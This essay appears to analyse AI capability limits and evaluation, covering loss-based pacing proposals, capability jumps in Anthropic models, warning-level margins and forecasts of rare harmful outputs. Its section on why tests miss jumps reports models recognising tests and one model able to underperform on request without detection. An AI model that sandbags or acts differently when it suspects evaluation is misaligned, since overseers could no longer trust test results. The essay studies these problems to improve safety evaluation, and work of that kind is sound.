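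On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed more broadly that companies should limit how far AI exceeds human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in AI's abilities. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

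The most obvious practical difficulty is comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes instead removes the difference. Companies would also need a common test set, which an independent organisation could probably provide.

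Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on an influential 2020 paper about scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

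Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about a year and a half of progress at the industry's usual rate, while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also singles out GPT-4o and o3.

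Kaplan's other two objections are about incentives. A company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. It could also respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that behaves in unintended ways. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

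*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give some of the actual text a probability of zero. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to tell it from an ordinary change in training.

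Larsen and colleagues also worry that if companies keep discovering better training methods while a limit stops them from using those methods, a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the limit as a first step, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve the rules later.

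Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Kaplan also connects this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of similar concerns.

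Training compute would be easier to audit than any of these, but it has become a weaker guide to capability. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is the threshold in California's SB 53, so a rule based on compute could miss a frontier model too.

A limit on capability after training would cover what Pachocki's measure leaves out, but a company can't reliably tell whether a model will exceed that limit until it has built the model. It can forecast the model's loss before starting the main run, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss almost that early. Companies could therefore use predicted loss to decide whether to begin pretraining, and measured capabilities to decide how much reinforcement learning to do and who may use the model.

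## Spotting a capability jump during training and testing

A company can correctly predict a model's loss and still be surprised by what the finished model can do. To tell a surprise from an ordinary good result, the company has to decide beforehand which results would fit the trend. A practical definition of a capability jump is a result above the prediction interval of the preceding trend.

With a 90% interval, about one result in 20 will land above the upper limit by chance. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gained 13 record-holders in 21 months, so someone watching only that line should expect a false alarm about every three years. A developer that checks 50 skills in each new model should expect two or three false alarms per model, so it would need a stricter limit, or a second test on fresh tasks before it reacts.

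### Claude Mythos Preview on two indexes

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a graph of its models' scores on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic split the trend at each of the three preceding models in turn, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and some readers described the release as more than eight months of ordinary progress, which is what two months at 4.3 times the usual pace equals.

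That reading depends heavily on two scores. On the graph, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. If each score could be off by three points, the true gain could be from four to 12 points, a pace of 23 to 73 points a year.

A model's distance from the old trend line is a steadier measure. In its next system card, for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. If Anthropic's models scatter around their line as much as the record-holders on Epoch's index do, the top of the 90% interval would be about three points above the line, and Mythos Preview would clearly count as a jump.

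Epoch AI's September data don't include Mythos Preview. The nearest public model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June, when Epoch's line was at 162.0, with an interval of 158.9 to 166.9. Epoch used Fable 5 to fit that line, but leaving it out lowers the predicted score only to 161.8, so by this test there was no jump.

The two tests also use different trends. Epoch's line follows the best model from any company, while Anthropic's follows only its own models. A line through the nine models that set Anthropic's record on Epoch's index, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, rises 14.0 points a year. The next models compare with it as follows:

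| Model | Release date | Anthropic's old line | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.8 | 155.9 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.4 | 157.7 | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 157.9 | 162.5 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 159.6 | 161.6 | +2.0 |

Fable 5 was also a jump for Anthropic on Epoch's index, because it scored above the upper limit of about 161.0 for a new Anthropic model in June. The result is borderline, though. The limit doesn't include the error in Fable 5's own score, and including it would raise the limit to roughly that score.

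Anthropic had fallen behind, so its jump didn't produce one in the industry's line. In late April its best public model was 5.8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 closed that gap and took the lead by less than a point. Anthropic's customers got a much better model than the company's record suggested, but it was about as good as expected for the best public model.

### What caused the jump

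The larger tier is the most convincing explanation. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was only a point above the old AECI trend. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos was above the trend because of its extra size. Opus 4.8 fits the same pattern. Opus 5 fits less well because it was two points above the old trend. That is within the normal scatter, but we'd also expect it if Anthropic's pace was rising, or if it had trained Opus 5 partly on a larger model's answers.

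The choice of benchmarks probably explains less. The AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic calls their selection the greatest uncertainty. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few could measure its score precisely. Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and found the slope ratio fairly stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data it had then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend.

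Outsiders can't easily repeat these checks because Anthropic published a graph without the numbers. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the values from the image. But Fable 5 scored 4.6 points above Anthropic's trend on the public index, which is reasonably close to Mythos Preview's 5.8 on the private one, so the internal benchmarks can't account for most of the jump.

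Differences between versions could hide part of a jump. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but its safeguards pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic published scores for the next version with and without such safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer, so an index made up mostly of short tests would miss some of that lead.

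Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on the date used for the comparison. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Epoch's line was at 157.9 and the upper limit of its interval was at about 162.2, slightly below Fable 5's score. A model as good as Fable 5 would therefore have narrowly counted as a jump for the whole industry on that date. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the February version was probably weaker than Fable 5, and other companies also had unreleased models that Epoch's line leaves out.

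Anthropic attributes the jump to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the key advances without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Human research and a larger model could both have contributed to the jump, since a company may need new methods to train a larger model well.

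### Setting a warning level

A developer can look for a jump before training ends by testing checkpoints, the snapshots it saves along the way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the run, forecast the score at each checkpoint, with a prediction interval.
2. Test every checkpoint on the same tasks, after giving it enough extra training and tools to attempt them.
3. Investigate any result above the interval before continuing the run.
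4. Set a warning level below the dangerous level, and decide in advance what will happen if a checkpoint reaches it.

The gap between the two levels has to cover everything that could go wrong before the company reacts:

margin = growth before the company can act + test error + later gains from better tools

Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous at 175 ECI points and needs 30 days to respond to a warning. It allows three points for test error and another three for later tools, about what GPT-5.5 Pro gained over GPT-5.5 by using more computation per answer. If it tests every 90 days and its models improve by 14 points a year, growth over the combined 120 days adds 4.6 points. The total margin is 10.6 points, so the warning level is 164.4.

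| Time between tests | Warning level at 14 points a year | Warning level at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 164.4 | 159.5 |
| 30 days | 166.7 | 164.2 |

More frequent testing helps most when progress is fast. But these margins are based on average growth, and a jump is growth well above average. Allowing for another surprise as large as Mythos Preview's 5.8 points would lower the warning level in the first cell to 158.6. The ordinary trend takes 14 months to rise from there to 175, and staff could easily learn to ignore an alarm that goes off more than a year early. A company could use the low level only to trigger more frequent tests, and a higher one to trigger a pause.

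An overall score is also a crude measure of danger, and within a training run, progress should be tracked by compute rather than calendar time. Suppose instead that the dangerous level is a 50% success rate on a test cyberattack, and that the odds of success triple whenever training compute doubles. The company allows for a factor of two in the odds for test error and a factor of three for later tools. If it tests at every doubling, the warning level is odds of 1 to 18, a success rate of about 5%. If it tests at every quadrupling, the warning level is 1 to 54, or just under 2%. A model at that lower level would fail every attempt in a 50-attempt test about 40% of the time.

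### Abilities that rarely show

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − success rate)^k

When Anthropic worked with Mozilla on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, the success rate was about 0.7%. At that rate, a test with 20 attempts would find nothing 87% of the time, but an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

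Anthropic then turned the task into a formal test with 250 trials. Mythos Preview very reliably picked the most exploitable flaws and built working exploits. It could use four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. In hindsight, Opus 4.6's two successes were a useful warning.

If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 250 failures, that upper limit is 1.2%.

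Some requests are also much more likely to succeed than others, so an average can hide the worst case. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the answers they sampled were harmless. The highest probability rose as they tested more prompts, and its negative logarithm tended to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

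For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of working and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase multiplies them by 0.75. The forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm | Chance that the worst prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
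| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results rather than two. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so in 72%.

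In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its estimates of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of five percentage points on these questions. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test prompt had made the harmful choice the likelier one.

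These forecasts apply to one finished model receiving more requests of the same kind, so a developer can't use them to predict what the next model will be able to do. Jones and colleagues also didn't test people who adapt their requests after each refusal. Their largest simulated deployment was 500,000 requests, while popular models receive billions a day.

The alternative is stronger elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, more computation or further training to bring out what a model can do. A developer can train the model directly on the task, or have a program search for prompts that work. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Their forecasts can help decide where to search, such as whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate many prompts with a cheap model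 or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference.

### Why tests miss a jump

Saturated tests are the simplest problem. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on all ten attempts, so a much better model would have got the same score. Anthropic now relies more on attacks against real software, which take longer and are harder to compare between models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary of the report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by the summer. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

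Weak elicitation can make a model look less able than it is. The original Firefox test understated what the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do, and the model did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable browser flaws. Anthropic thinks the model had identified those flaws as the best targets, failed to exploit them, and so spent too little time on flaws it could exploit.

Time limits have a similar effect. An outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group attributed the missed insight to poor judgment and overconfidence, combined with too little time, so Anthropic treats the result as a minimum.

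A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test 6.5% of the time, although its output mentioned this only 1.1% of the time. Suspicion alone doesn't mean that a model is hiding an ability. But GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to, with little risk of detection, so a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

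Better tools can raise a model's ability after release, without new training. For example, an improved scaffold probably accounts for some of the recent gains on the Remote Labor Index. A pre-release test measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time, so developers should repeat it when the tools improve. If the model is open-weight, the developer can use the new results to warn people but can't recall the model.

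### What developers did with their thresholds

Anthropic has two warning levels for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September, it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower level but not the higher, with some uncertainty. For AI research, the company asks whether a model could replace its researchers and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

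In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main evidence was that staff used the model every day and it didn't seem close to doing a senior researcher's job. This evidence is sensible, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic can collect it only after staff start using the model.

If a model is weaker than an earlier one, its developer can skip a lot of testing by relying on its assessment of the earlier model. In May, Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Opus 4.8 partly on the fact that the model didn't advance the company's frontier. But any mistake about the stronger model carries over, and a model with a lower overall score could still be better at one dangerous skill.

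In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. It also asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the danger arrives.

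METR (2026) then assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, using a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. This evidence is much broader than a single staff survey, but most of it came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

The most serious finding came later, in METR's review of Anthropic's models of 15 July, which appeared 113 days after that date. METR rated the models as low-risk but plausibly past the early-warning threshold for automated research. In 113 days, models improve by 4.3 points at a rate of 14 points a year, or by nine points at the rate of 29 points a year on METR's graph of Anthropic's models. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been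 crossed.

Part of the problem is imprecise measurement. METR's range for Anthropic's pace is so wide that a company waiting for clear proof of a doubling could wait a long time. It could instead act as soon as a doubling falls within the plausible range. Under that rule, Anthropic would have acted in August, when it privately considered a more than twofold speed-up plausible.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Sometimes they will be right to do so, because they set thresholds before they know what the models will be like. But a company that moves the threshold every time a model crosses it no longer has a warning system. The company would be more credible if it published its reason for a change and had an outside reviewer agree to the change before releasing the model.

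Capability jumps are hardest to spot in biology. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher level, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that the current tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable because nobody can safely test whether a model can help to build a new weapon. Testers have to use stand-ins, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and a model could improve gradually on these while its ability to combine the steps rises suddenly. Cybersecurity testers can count working exploits directly, and they had seen two from Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview produced them routinely.
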